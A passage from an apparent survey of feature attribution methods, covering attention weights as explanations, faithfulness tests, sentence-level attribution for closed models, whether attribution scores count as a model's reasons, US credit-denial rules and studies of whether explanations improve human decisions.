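The analyst has to choose whether to explain one token, a sentence (usually by adding the log probabilities of its tokens) or the whole answer. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France, and the answer begins "Paris. Its population is". The word "France" probably has a large effect on "Paris". But once "Paris" is in the text, removing "France" from the prompt may hardly change the population figure that comes next. The result also depends on whether the analyst keeps the answer fixed or lets the model write a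 new one.

Removing a word can mean several things. Deleting it shifts the positions of the other words and may leave an ungrammatical sentence. Setting its embedding to zero keeps its position but gives the model an input that may never have appeared in training. Replacing it with another word adds a new meaning.

Scores for single tokens can also miss phrases. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a text as follows:

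| Words present | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| "not" | 0 |
| "good" | 2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

The Shapley values are −2 for "not" and 0 for "good". They add up correctly, but they make "good" look irrelevant and "not" look negative in itself. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) gives a real example from a film review containing the words "very little positive". The model correctly classified the review as negative, but several methods picked out isolated words such as "positive".

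Sun describes a similar problem in fact-checking, where a verdict can depend on a match between two passages. If a claim mentions "the most populous county in the USA" and the evidence mentions "Los Angeles County", the connection between the two phrases matters more than any single word. Some methods therefore score pairs of tokens or phrases. Methods that score pairs of phrases did best on most of the properties Sun tested, but there are many pairs to consider. A text of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs of single tokens.

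### Attention weights

Many language models contain numbers that look like ready-made word scores. Attention is the mechanism that combines information from different positions in the text. It gives each position a weight and takes the weighted average:

h = α₁·h₁ + α₂·h₂ + … + αₙ·hₙ

Here hₜ is the hidden state, the list of numbers the model has computed for position t, and αₜ is the attention weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The model already computes them and uses them in its calculation, so displaying them as a heatmap takes almost no extra work.

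An attention weight is more like a coefficient than a contribution. If a hidden state would add 0.1 to the output at full weight, it adds 0.09 with a weight of 0.9. A state that would add 5 at full weight adds 0.5 with a weight of 0.1. The hidden state at a word's position may also contain information about other words, because earlier parts of the network have mixed information from different positions. For example, a large weight on "was" may bring in information that came from "waste".

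### The 2019 exchange

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights behave as importance scores should. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text in order and pass information from word to word. The tasks included classifying film reviews and hospital notes, and answering questions.

Their first experiment compared the attention weights with gradients and with the effect of leaving out each word. On film reviews from IMDb, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with leaving words out. On newsgroup posts, both were around 0.1. The correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65 on both datasets when a simpler network processed each word separately, which suggests that mixing information between positions partly caused the low correlations.

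They then shuffled the weights of a trained model while keeping the hidden states fixed. The output often barely changed, even when one word had started with a very large weight. In a third experiment, they searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a text classifier's output by no more than 0.01. They found very different weights for many texts. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times. The main exceptions were notes about patients with diabetes, where a few words often determine the classification.

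In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the other two experiments. Jain and Wallace had inserted new weights by hand, separately for each text, so no trained model had produced them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, each with its own weight, and the classifier reduces them to a single number, so many sets of weights unsurprisingly give the same result.

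Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The first replaced attention with equal weights. This hardly affected performance on two news datasets, and they set those datasets aside because there was little reason to explain a model by a part it didn't need. The second trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights vary from that alone. The weights were stable for short film-review sentences but varied considerably for records of patients without diabetes.

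In the third test, they trained a whole network to match the original predictions while making its attention weights as different as possible. This showed that a trained model can make nearly the same predictions with quite different attention weights, though for a given change in the predictions, the weights differed less than those Jain and Wallace had found. On IMDb, the new network had an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

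The last test gave fixed attention weights to a simple network that sees each word without its context. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this network. Its F1 scores were:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
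| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to differ | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every dataset, while the deliberately different ones usually did much worse. The IMDb result is the most convincing because the network that supplied the different weights still had an F1 score of 0.905 there, whereas its score on diabetes had fallen to 0.690. The original weights are therefore not arbitrary. But as with tests that retrain a model, the fact that the weights help a second network doesn't prove that the first network relied on the same words.

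The two papers disagree about whether an explanation must be unique. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction, so a heatmap of either is misleading. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention provides an explanation, which need not be the only one.

Their reply works for a review that calls a film both boring and badly acted. Either complaint might be enough to make the review negative, so a heatmap showing only one is incomplete but not false. The reply works less well for "was", because that word is little evidence that a reviewer disliked a film. More likely, the hidden state at "was" contained much the same information as the one at "waste", and neither heatmap shows which word supplied it. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that several plausible explanations may exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter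 accept that uniqueness is a sensible requirement for anyone who wants a single faithful account, and say that their own results should make such readers cautious.

Researchers have since tried to repair attention more often than defend the raw weights. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several repairs, such as training the model to give most words zero weight and accounting for the size of the hidden states. It also cites Bastings and Filippova, who ask why anyone needs attention for this purpose when other methods score the input directly. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the 2019 debate relied mainly on experiments, and reports a later view that the answer depends heavily on the task.

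Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against using attention as an explanation are incorrect. They isolate the effective part of the weights, which they call "efficient attention", and report that it gives minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in tasks that require context. This supports using a processed version of attention, but not the usual heatmap of raw weights. In a transformer, the analyst must also choose among many layers, each with several sets of weights.

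### Controlling how many words remain

Huang and Chan found that a recent test of word scores rewarded methods for giving high scores in general. The test keeps each word with a probability equal to its score, sets the embeddings of the others to zero, and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. A "sufficiency" score is high if keeping the high-scoring words preserves the output, and a "comprehensiveness" score is high if removing them changes it.

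Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and another gives the squares of those scores, 0.81, 0.36 and 0.09. Both methods rank the words identically, but the test keeps 1.8 words on average for the first and 1.26 for the second. On IMDb reviews, the test kept an average of 80 words with random scores and 18 with Integrated Gradients. The random scores got the better sufficiency result, 0.132 against 0.089.

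The correction raises all of a method's scores to whatever power makes their average equal a chosen value, so that every method keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeated the test for averages from 5% to 95% and summarised each method by the area under the resulting curve. They used two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three classification datasets and two that required longer answers. For the longer answers, they tested every fifth token and averaged the results.

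No method clearly won on sufficiency. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, which combines gradients with a form of attention, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models. It scored 0.919 on the first model, where random scores got 0.779, and 0.520 on the second, where random scores got 0.499. Nearly three-quarters of the larger lead over random scores comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions. Without BoolQ, the averages on the first model are about 0.55 for Grad-ELLM, 0.57 for raw attention from the last layer and 0.50 for random scores. These results don't show that Grad-ELLM is generally better, or that raw attention is worse than the gradient methods.

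More importantly, the methods beat random scores only when more than about half the words remained. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models needed more context or the methods had put the most important words in the wrong order. They acknowledge that zeroed embeddings may also still be unfamiliar to the model. Even methods that do well on removal tests may not suit every purpose. Sun found that highlighted words could score well for faithfulness and still be poor indicators of whether a model had used the documents supplied with a question.

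### Sentence scores for closed models

People who can only send prompts to a company's model and read the replies cannot see its gradients or attention weights. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) developed a method for this situation in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*. The user picks a sentence in the answer, and the method estimates which sentences in the prompt influenced it. They score sentences rather than tokens on the grounds that a sentence expresses a complete thought, while a token is often ambiguous.

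The method first trains a substitute model on prompts and the closed model's answers. The substitute learns to tell real prompt-answer pairs from mismatched ones, including pairs with parts missing. A second, small network then learns to select the prompt sentences that fit the chosen answer sentence and leave out those that fit it badly. A penalty keeps the selection short.

To test the selections, Rezaee and colleagues gave models lists of facts and asked for short biographies. They then ran each model again, once with only the selected facts and once with only the others. Another model judged how far each new text supported the chosen sentence, on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference between the two results should be large if the selected facts mattered:

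| Method of selection | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Rezaee and colleagues' method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, adapted to sentences | 0.131 | 0.250 |
| The model's own ratings of the facts | 0.066 | 0.289 |
| Random | −0.244 | −0.283 |

Rezaee and colleagues say that their method beats the models' own ratings, which are a different kind of explanation. On this measure, it does so for Llama but not for Gemma. The size of the difference also depends on the test for whether a sentence has survived. When they compared sentence embeddings instead, their method's difference was only 0.023 for both models, while LIME's was about 0.30.

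The new method's main advantage is that it needs fewer queries in total when used on more than 20 prompts. LIME needed 1,000 queries for each prompt, while the new method needs 20,000 to prepare and none afterwards. But the small network bases its scores on patterns in past answers, without testing the closed model on the prompt in question. It can learn that two sentences usually go together even if the closed model would have written the second without the first. Removing a fact from the prompt is also an imperfect check, because the model may already have learned that fact in training.

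### Training a model to support removal

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, try to use training to solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. They set two conditions for a faithful attribution. "Agreement" means the scores predict the effects of interventions on the model within a stated tolerance. "Validity" means training has prepared the model for those interventions.

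Training for Steerling-8B replaces a random share of the tokens, from none to all, with a mask marker, and the model learns to predict the originals. The marker thus comes to represent "no information at this position". Earlier work had used masking in the same way when fine-tuning existing models. Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so a model built this way can still be useful.

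This training largely meets the validity condition for masking whole tokens. Agreement is less certain because Madsen and colleagues define a token's score as the fall in the output when the mask replaces it, but calculate the scores with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. The two quantities can be very different. In the running example, if zeros were the trained masks, removing one feature at a time would lower the output by 11 or 9, while Integrated Gradients gives scores of 5 and 6. The scores would not predict the effects of removal, even though the model had been trained on inputs masked this way.

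Madsen and colleagues describe the path from the mask to the word as passing through states that the model was trained on, but masking supplies only the two ends. A vector halfway between the mask and "waste" is neither a mask nor a word. Their four interpretability metrics concern concepts, which are internal features with human-readable labels, and don't test the input scores. An analyst could test those scores directly by masking each token in turn and comparing the change in output with the token's score. For a short prompt, it might be simpler to report those changes as the scores.

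Training a model to handle masks changes the model. This would be a problem if a company trained a copy of its model this way and offered the copy's scores as explanations of the original, but it isn't one when the explained model is also the one people use, as with Steerling-8B.

A model trained to fill gaps also learns to treat a mask as a hidden word to infer. In "Barack Obama, the 44th president", it can probably infer "Obama" from the other words, so masking that word may change the output very little, even if the model uses it when it is present. The score would then resemble a conditional Shapley value, which also uses the remaining features to infer the missing ones. Using a mask the model saw in training makes the removal test fairer, but the analyst still has to decide whether this kind of removal suits the question.

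*Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains models that answer questions about images so that their saliency maps highlight the regions people consider important. People draw boxes around these regions, and the training reward includes the share of the map that falls inside the box, so a map with 6 of its 10 points there scores 0.6. Gong and colleagues report better answers after this training. But a map that highlights the expected region is weaker evidence of what the model used, because training rewarded such maps. The maps also count only the direct contributions of image patches, so a patch outside the box could still affect the answer through other tokens. Training with randomly masked words doesn't teach a model which words people expect it to use, so the resulting scores can still show that it relies on the wrong ones.

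## Whether feature scores are the model's reasons

People who report feature scores often present them as reasons, as in "the model refused the loan because of her income". When a person gives a reason for her decision, she usually names a factor that affected it and treats that factor as counting in its favour. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar is true of a model. The question matters in lending because US law entitles refused applicants to reasons, and many lenders take those reasons from feature scores.

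### Three kinds of reason for a refusal

Suppose a loan officer, instead of the lender's model, refuses the applicant with an income of 1 and a debt of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* distinguishes normative reasons from motivating reasons. Normative reasons favour or justify an action, as a well-informed, impartial observer would judge it. Motivating reasons are those that the person acting takes to favour the action and that guide her. Explanatory reasons are broader and include anything that helps explain why someone acted.

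Cappelen and Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), quote an example of the difference between explaining and motivating. John punches Peter because Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge of the betrayal explains the punch, but what motivates John is a fact about Peter, the betrayal itself. The applicant's refusal divides in the same way:

| Kind of reason | The officer refuses her | The model refuses her |
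|---|---|---|
| Normative | Her debt makes default likely | Her debt makes default likely |
| Motivating | The officer takes her debt to count against lending | Disputed |
| Explanatory | The officer read her debt on the form | The form gave a debt of 4, and the model multiplies debt by −2 |

A motivating reason can be a bad one. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, describe a man who gives blood because the donation service will test it for a disease he thinks he has. The test motivates him but doesn't justify the donation, because he could ask his doctor for one without putting anyone else at risk.

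Feature scores fit easily into the bottom row of the table because they describe how the output depends on the input. They do not belong in the top row, because the applicant's SHAP score for income is −3 whether or not people with low incomes default more often. The dispute is therefore about the middle row.

### The case for reading explanations as reasons

In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli starts from how people judge one another's decisions. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents want to know what the members believed and what they were trying to protect, not what happened in the members' brains. Zerilli argues that when a machine takes over a human's job, the same standard should normally apply to it.

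Zerilli relies on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting something's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A chess player can predict a computer's next move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without tracing the electricity through its circuits. Zerilli claims that something in machines can play the same part in an explanation as beliefs do, and that this is enough if it makes the machines' behaviour easier to predict. He doesn't claim that machines literally have beliefs.

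Zerilli's main example is a network that sorts prisoners into high and low risk using 80 facts about each one. He treats those facts as the network's beliefs about the prisoner, and the patterns it learned in training as general beliefs, such as "an offence more serious than 8 by someone older than 21 means high risk". Anyone who knew all these general beliefs could predict that the network would classify a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender with an offence of seriousness 7 as low risk. Zerilli says the network's desire is simply to assign risk scores, which he admits is rather trivial.

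Zerilli applies this to feature scores. He thinks sensitivity analysis and saliency maps can reveal that a network "believes" a certain feature suggests a cat. His clearest example is a classifier of wolves and huskies that Ribeiro and colleagues explained with LIME. The scores pointed to snow in the background, which Zerilli translates as a belief that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone can see that this is a bad reason, because snow is not part of what makes an animal a wolf, so a critic can use the explanation to challenge the classifier.

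Zerilli holds that an explanation must be brief and must predict what the system will do. A short list of scores is brief, but its predictive power is doubtful. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested SHAP and Integrated Gradients on trained networks, neither did much better than chance at showing which way to change a feature, so those scores fail Zerilli's test for that kind of prediction. He also accepts that an explanation that doesn't mention beliefs would be just as good if it were brief and predictive. "The classifier responds to snow" and "the classifier believes that snow indicates a wolf" lead to the same predictions, so his argument allows for talk of reasons but gives little cause to prefer it.

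A heatmap is also less specific than a belief such as "snow indicates a wolf", because it only marks part of the image. If the snow is highlighted, the classifier might be responding to its whiteness, its smooth texture or the absence of grass, and the viewer has to choose among these. Cinà, Röber and colleagues criticized medical heatmaps for this in *Semantic match* (2023). A bright area on a chest X-ray could reflect the shape of a shadow or the edge of an inserted tube. The researchers think scores work better for tables, where each feature already has a clear meaning, as "debt" does. For images, finding out what mattered requires further tests, such as showing the classifier a husky on white sand.

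In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue on different grounds for explanations that give reasons. They imagine a company that uses software to rank job applicants. The software ranks April, a Black woman, last, perhaps because of her race and sex, and nobody at the company made that choice. Baum and colleagues want a human decision-maker, Herbert, who can properly take the blame for such a decision. But Herbert is responsible only if he can know what he is doing, which requires an explanation of the software's recommendation.

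They think reasons are especially useful when Herbert disagrees with the software's ranking. Suppose the software lowers April's score mainly because of a two-year gap in her employment, but Herbert knows she spent those years on a relevant degree. He can't tell from her rank alone whether it reflects something he missed, but if he also sees that the gap lowered her score most, he can discount the gap.

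A feature score would be enough for Herbert in that case, because he judges for himself whether a gap should matter. It would help less if the software had used her postcode or hobbies as a substitute for race, because seeing "postcode" at the top of a list wouldn't tell him that it stood in for race. Baum and colleagues treat software that gives reasons as something developers still have to work out how to build. Their argument shows why Herbert would want reasons, but not that existing scores are reasons.

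### The case against

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, replies to both Zerilli and Baum and colleagues. He divides theories of motivating reasons into two families and argues that neither fits a black-box model:

1. On causal or dispositional theories, a motivating reason depends on states that cause an action or dispose someone to act. The person must also have a normative attitude, which means taking something to count in favour of the action. It is unclear how the internal states of a black-box model could amount to such an attitude.
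2. On interpretative theories, giving someone's reasons means showing the decision in a positive light from that person's point of view. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer questions about why the person thought the decision was right, and answer them accurately. The person must also have concerns and beliefs that others can recognise. Black-box models and the methods for explaining them do not meet these conditions.

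Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these models better, and that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of a model and rely on it too heavily.

The lender's formula illustrates his point. If the officer says he refused the applicant because of her debt, she can ask why debt should count against her. He might answer that people with large debts often fall behind when an unexpected bill arrives. If she asks the same question about the model, the only answer is that the coefficient of debt is −2. A statistician could add that past borrowers with more debt defaulted more often, which explains why training produced −2. But that is the statistician's justification for using the model, which itself contains only the number.

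Zerilli would probably reject the demand for a normative attitude, because he thinks it is enough that treating a system as having beliefs makes it easier to predict. Dennett applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat. Anyone who accepts this can also say that a loan model has reasons, but the word then no longer implies that anything in the model weighs one consideration against another. Graff's warning about users still applies, because most people who hear "the model's reasons" will not understand the word in this weaker sense.

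Graff's condition requires accurate answers, so a language model does not meet it just by turning a list of SHAP scores into a fluent letter about why debt is a concern. The letter's account of unexpected bills would come from the language model's general knowledge, and the loan model may have learned to penalise debt for some other statistical reason. Graff's later dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, goes further and argues that present AI systems, and any likely in the foreseeable future, lack moral reasons altogether because they do not share a human form of life. The case against calling feature scores reasons does not depend on this broader claim.

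In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters disputes the argument, made by several authors, that human decisions are just as opaque as those of AI and that simple reasons should therefore satisfy us in both cases. Peters argues that giving a reason often changes how a person behaves afterwards. A loan officer who tells one applicant that her debt is too high is under some pressure to refuse the next applicant with the same debt. Giving the reason makes him more predictable, even if it did not perfectly describe his thinking.

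A feature score does not commit the model to treating a feature value the same way in other cases. In the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·x1 + x1·x2², x2 = 3 has a Shapley value of 4.5 when x1 is 1 but 0 when x1 is 0, so someone who read the first score as a commitment would be wrong about the second case. A fixed model does treat identical inputs identically, but that consistency is unrelated to the reasons a lender prints in a letter. The lender could connect those reasons to the model's behavior by checking whether the model treats similar applicants as the letters suggest.

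Babic and colleagues accept that people want motivating reasons from an explanation, but argue that LIME and SHAP cannot supply them. In their example, a black-box model refuses Steve a loan. LIME's coefficients for him would differ from those for another applicant, Stacey, because a straight line can follow a curve closely at one point but not everywhere. Babic and colleagues call LIME's explanation a rationalisation of the model's decision to refuse Steve.

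Some would ask for a justification of a decision instead of an account of what caused it. When an appeals court reviews a judge's decision, it normally asks whether the stated reasons are good ones, and doesn't try to discover what moved the judge. In the same way, a patient low on a kidney waiting list should be told whether the list balances need, chances of success and fairness acceptably. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, likewise find that people affected by a decision ask why it is right as well as how the system produced it.

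No feature score can justify a decision, but whether a decision is justified can depend on facts about the model. Babic and colleagues themselves suggest that a patient's race should perhaps never enter the calculation, whatever the consequences. Someone has to find out what information a system uses to know whether it follows that rule. To show that understanding an algorithm need not make people trust it, they also imagine a kidney algorithm that is fair except that it lowers the chances of people who drive red sports cars. The example also shows that people may discover an unfair rule only by looking at how the algorithm works.

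### Explanations without the model's reasons

Feature scores can be useful without being the model's reasons. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends them against critics who call them rationalisations. The critics point out that, in methods such as LIME, the explanation model computes something very different from the original model and sometimes makes different predictions, and they infer that it can only mislead.

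Fleisher replies that scientists often learn from false models. A physics student who calculates how fast a sledge will slide may leave out friction. Every real slope has some friction, but the calculation still shows how the steepness of the hill affects the speed. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's linear model works similarly. An explanation can therefore help someone understand the original model without matching it perfectly or copying its algorithm.

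This answers the claim that LIME could never explain anything, but the quality of a particular LIME explanation depends on how well its linear model fits the true outputs. A user who sees how far the linear model misses those outputs, as it did in the running example, can treat the scores as a rough guide near the input, but a user who sees only the scores can't tell how large the error is.

The charge of rationalisation also applies less widely than its supporters suggest. Exact Shapley values and gradients can still mislead, but they are computed from the original model rather than a substitute. Babic and colleagues nevertheless say that their comments on LIME apply equally to SHAP.

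Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, questions whether explanations of a model's outputs are causal. A trained model is a mathematical function, and the same model can run on a laptop or in a data centre. If an overheated chip makes the laptop print the wrong number, the model's output is still the number a working machine would have printed, so the chip explains only what the laptop did. Buijsman concludes that causal explanations apply to the machines that run a model. The model's output is explained by its dependence on the input, in that if the input had been different, the output might have been too.

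People explain a refusal by the applicant's debt, never the debt by the refusal. Yet the dependence between input and output seems to run both ways, because software can work backwards from a desired output to the nearest input that would produce it. Buijsman answers that any computer running the model must process the input before it reaches the output, so the output depends on the input and not the other way round.

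Buijsman counts feature importance among the methods that examine how a model's output depends on its input, since they look at what the model would output for other inputs. That description fits occlusion exactly, because an occlusion score comes from one such comparison. It fits Shapley values less well, because they average many comparisons, and the separate results can't be recovered from the average. The scores also leave out how the model depends on its training data, which Buijsman considers important. His example is face recognition systems that made more mistakes on people with darker skin because the training images showed mostly people with lighter skin, a cause that scores for the pixels of one photograph could not reveal.

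Buijsman denies that these explanations are causal, while Graff prefers causal ones, but the difference hardly affects how a reader should use a score. Both can read a score as a description of how the output depends on the input, without assuming that the model believes or wants anything. In *Explainable AI and the philosophy of reasons*, Logins (2025) proposes moving the field from causal explanations to explanations by reasons. Anyone who adopts this proposal would need to say where the reasons come from, since the scores do not contain them.

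### Whether a score measures a reason's strength

Even if a model has reasons in Zerilli's sense, a score may not measure the strength of a reason. The two are easy to confuse because people often speak of weighing reasons, and many scores have a sign and add up to the output, like weights on a pair of scales.

In the running example, 9 of the 11 points depend on both features together, so any split of those 9 points between the features is a convention, like dividing the credit for opening a bank vault between two keys that are both required.

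The convention can also hide a difference that matters a great deal to the person concerned. Suppose lender A refuses anyone who has either a low income or a high debt, and lender B refuses only people who have both. In this table 1 means a refusal:

| The applicant has | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Low income and high debt | 1 | 1 |
| Low income only | 1 | 0 |
| High debt only | 1 | 0 |
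| Neither | 0 | 0 |

Suppose lender A refuses applicants with either low income or high debt, while lender B refuses only those with both. An applicant with both problems is refused by each lender. If refusal is scored as 1 and the baseline is an applicant with neither problem, the Shapley values are ½ for income and ½ for debt at both lenders. At lender A, the first problem added contributes 1 and the second contributes 0, while at lender B the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1. The Shapley values are the same even though either problem is a sufficient reason for refusal at lender A and neither is sufficient at lender B. Paying off the debt would get the applicant a loan from lender B but not from lender A.

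An analyst can avoid the arbitrary split by reporting the joint effect separately. In the running example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, the scores are 2 for x1, 0 for x2 and 9 for their joint effect. Lender A's scores are 1, 1 and −1, with the −1 arising because the second problem adds nothing to the first. Lender B's are 0, 0 and 1. These lists distinguish the lenders, but they grow quickly, since ten features form 1,023 groups. They also depend on the baseline, as other contributions do.

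*Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) applies the idea of strength to the neurons in a network. It gives each neuron a "reason vector" and reports that changing a neuron according to its vector changes the output as expected. This is evidence that the vectors describe the network correctly. It doesn't answer Graff's question, because a neuron can predictably affect an output without the network taking anything to count in favour of that output.

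### Stated reasons in lending

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit to a consumer must state the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The rule comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it. A lender may not say only that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the required score. According to the official commentary on the regulation, more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

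A lender can turn feature scores into such a statement in five steps:

1. Choose a comparison group, and score each feature of the application against it.
2. Add up the scores of features that belong together, such as the balances on several credit cards.
3. Keep the features that counted against the applicant.
4. Rank them by the size of their scores and take at most four.
5. Replace each one with a standard phrase, such as "amount of existing debt".

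The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. The other compares them with the average for people who only just passed. For a model that simply adds up its terms, these are the same calculations as SHAP with two different baselines, and they can produce different reasons. Suppose people who barely pass the lender's formula, 3·income − 2·debt, have an average income of 1.5 and an average debt of 2:

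| Comparison group | Income | Debt | Principal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | −3 | 0 | Income |
| Applicants who barely passed | −1.5 | −4 | Debt |

Depending on the method, the same refusal by the same formula leads to a letter about income or a letter about debt. Both letters would be true, and the commentary allows both methods. The applicant probably wants to know what separated her from people who got a loan, which the second letter covers. Neither letter includes advice on how to reach the required total, because each only lists where she fell short.

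Grouping features can also change which reason the letter lists first. If income scores −3 and three separate debts score −2 each, income comes first when the lender lists the debts separately, but debt comes first when the lender combines them into one score of −6.

If a model has interactions, its factors don't have separate points to compare, so the lender also has to choose an attribution method. Suppose the running example were a risk score in which x1 is the number of recent missed payments and x2 is the number of new accounts. Shapley values would rank missed payments first, while Integrated Gradients would rank new accounts first. With only two features, the letter would include both, but with dozens, the choice of method could determine which ones it lists.

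The commentary also requires the stated reasons to relate to factors that the system actually scored. This counts against using conditional Shapley values in such letters, because they can give a score to a feature that the model never uses. Zerilli discusses a similar case, in which an explanation cites race although the model uses only age and criminal history, which correlate with race. He thinks the explanation would be partly misleading but still valuable if it predicted the risk scores. An auditor looking for discrimination might agree, but a lender could not use the explanation to state the factors it had scored.

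The law requires less explanation than a philosopher might. Under the commentary, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The applicant learns which factors produced the refusal, but not why the lender thinks they should matter, so the statement is an explanatory reason in the terms used above.

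The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain fully automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" (quoted in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*). In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and that she had to be able to understand which of her personal data the company had used and how. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help. A lender can find that out by running the model on different data, but a list of SHAP scores would not show it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 also contains a right to an explanation of the main elements of some decisions that rely on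 high-risk systems, which include most software for judging people's creditworthiness.

### Whether scores improve people's decisions

Many organisations use a model only to advise a person, who makes the final decision. If feature scores help that person decide better, it may not matter whether the scores count as reasons in the philosophical sense. But good advice doesn't automatically lead to good decisions, as *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) shows from a series of experiments on AI advice in general.

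In one study, by Schemmer and others, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, then saw the answer of a system that was right 86% of the time. They were right 53.9% of the time with its help and 55.5% without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another study, Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job candidates. Recruiters with a system that was 85% accurate did worse than those with one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they put in less effort. People can therefore rely on good advice too little, as in the first study, or too much, as in the second. An explanation would have to help them tell the system's mistakes from its correct answers, which is harder than raising or lowering their trust in it.

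Ribeiro and colleagues showed a faulty classifier of wolves and huskies to 27 students who had taken a course in machine learning. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. But the researchers had chosen the training pictures so that the classifier would learn to use the background, and snow is easy to recognise. The result shows that scores can expose an obvious fault to people with some training.

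An explanation may also influence people merely by being there. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) tested for this by including a "placebo" explanation as a control. Without one, researchers cannot separate the effect of the information in the scores from the effect of having something to read. The study found that feature attributions were of only marginal use to people making decisions, and in some cases led to worse decisions.

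A larger trial tested heatmaps in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and chest X-rays. Some cases came with predictions from an ordinary model, and others with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time on their own. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points:

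| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points that the clinicians had lost, which could be due to chance. Some heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, so the clinicians could have seen that something was wrong. Baum and colleagues expect explanations to be most useful in this situation, when an expert disagrees with a machine that is wrong. The trial doesn't rule out that explanations can help there, but a clinician using a heatmap still has to notice that the highlighted region is irrelevant and work out what that means for the prediction.

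Buijsman suggests changing how opaque systems are used instead of how they are explained. He would avoid having them make recommendations that people merely check, and would use them in ways that let people explain the final decision without referring to the system. For example, a loan officer might let a model point out unusual entries in an application, look into them and then decide for her own reasons. The applicant could ask her why debt should count, and she would have to stand by her answer in the next case. This works only if the officer really makes the decision, and Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters suggests that people put less effort into deciding as the system gets better.
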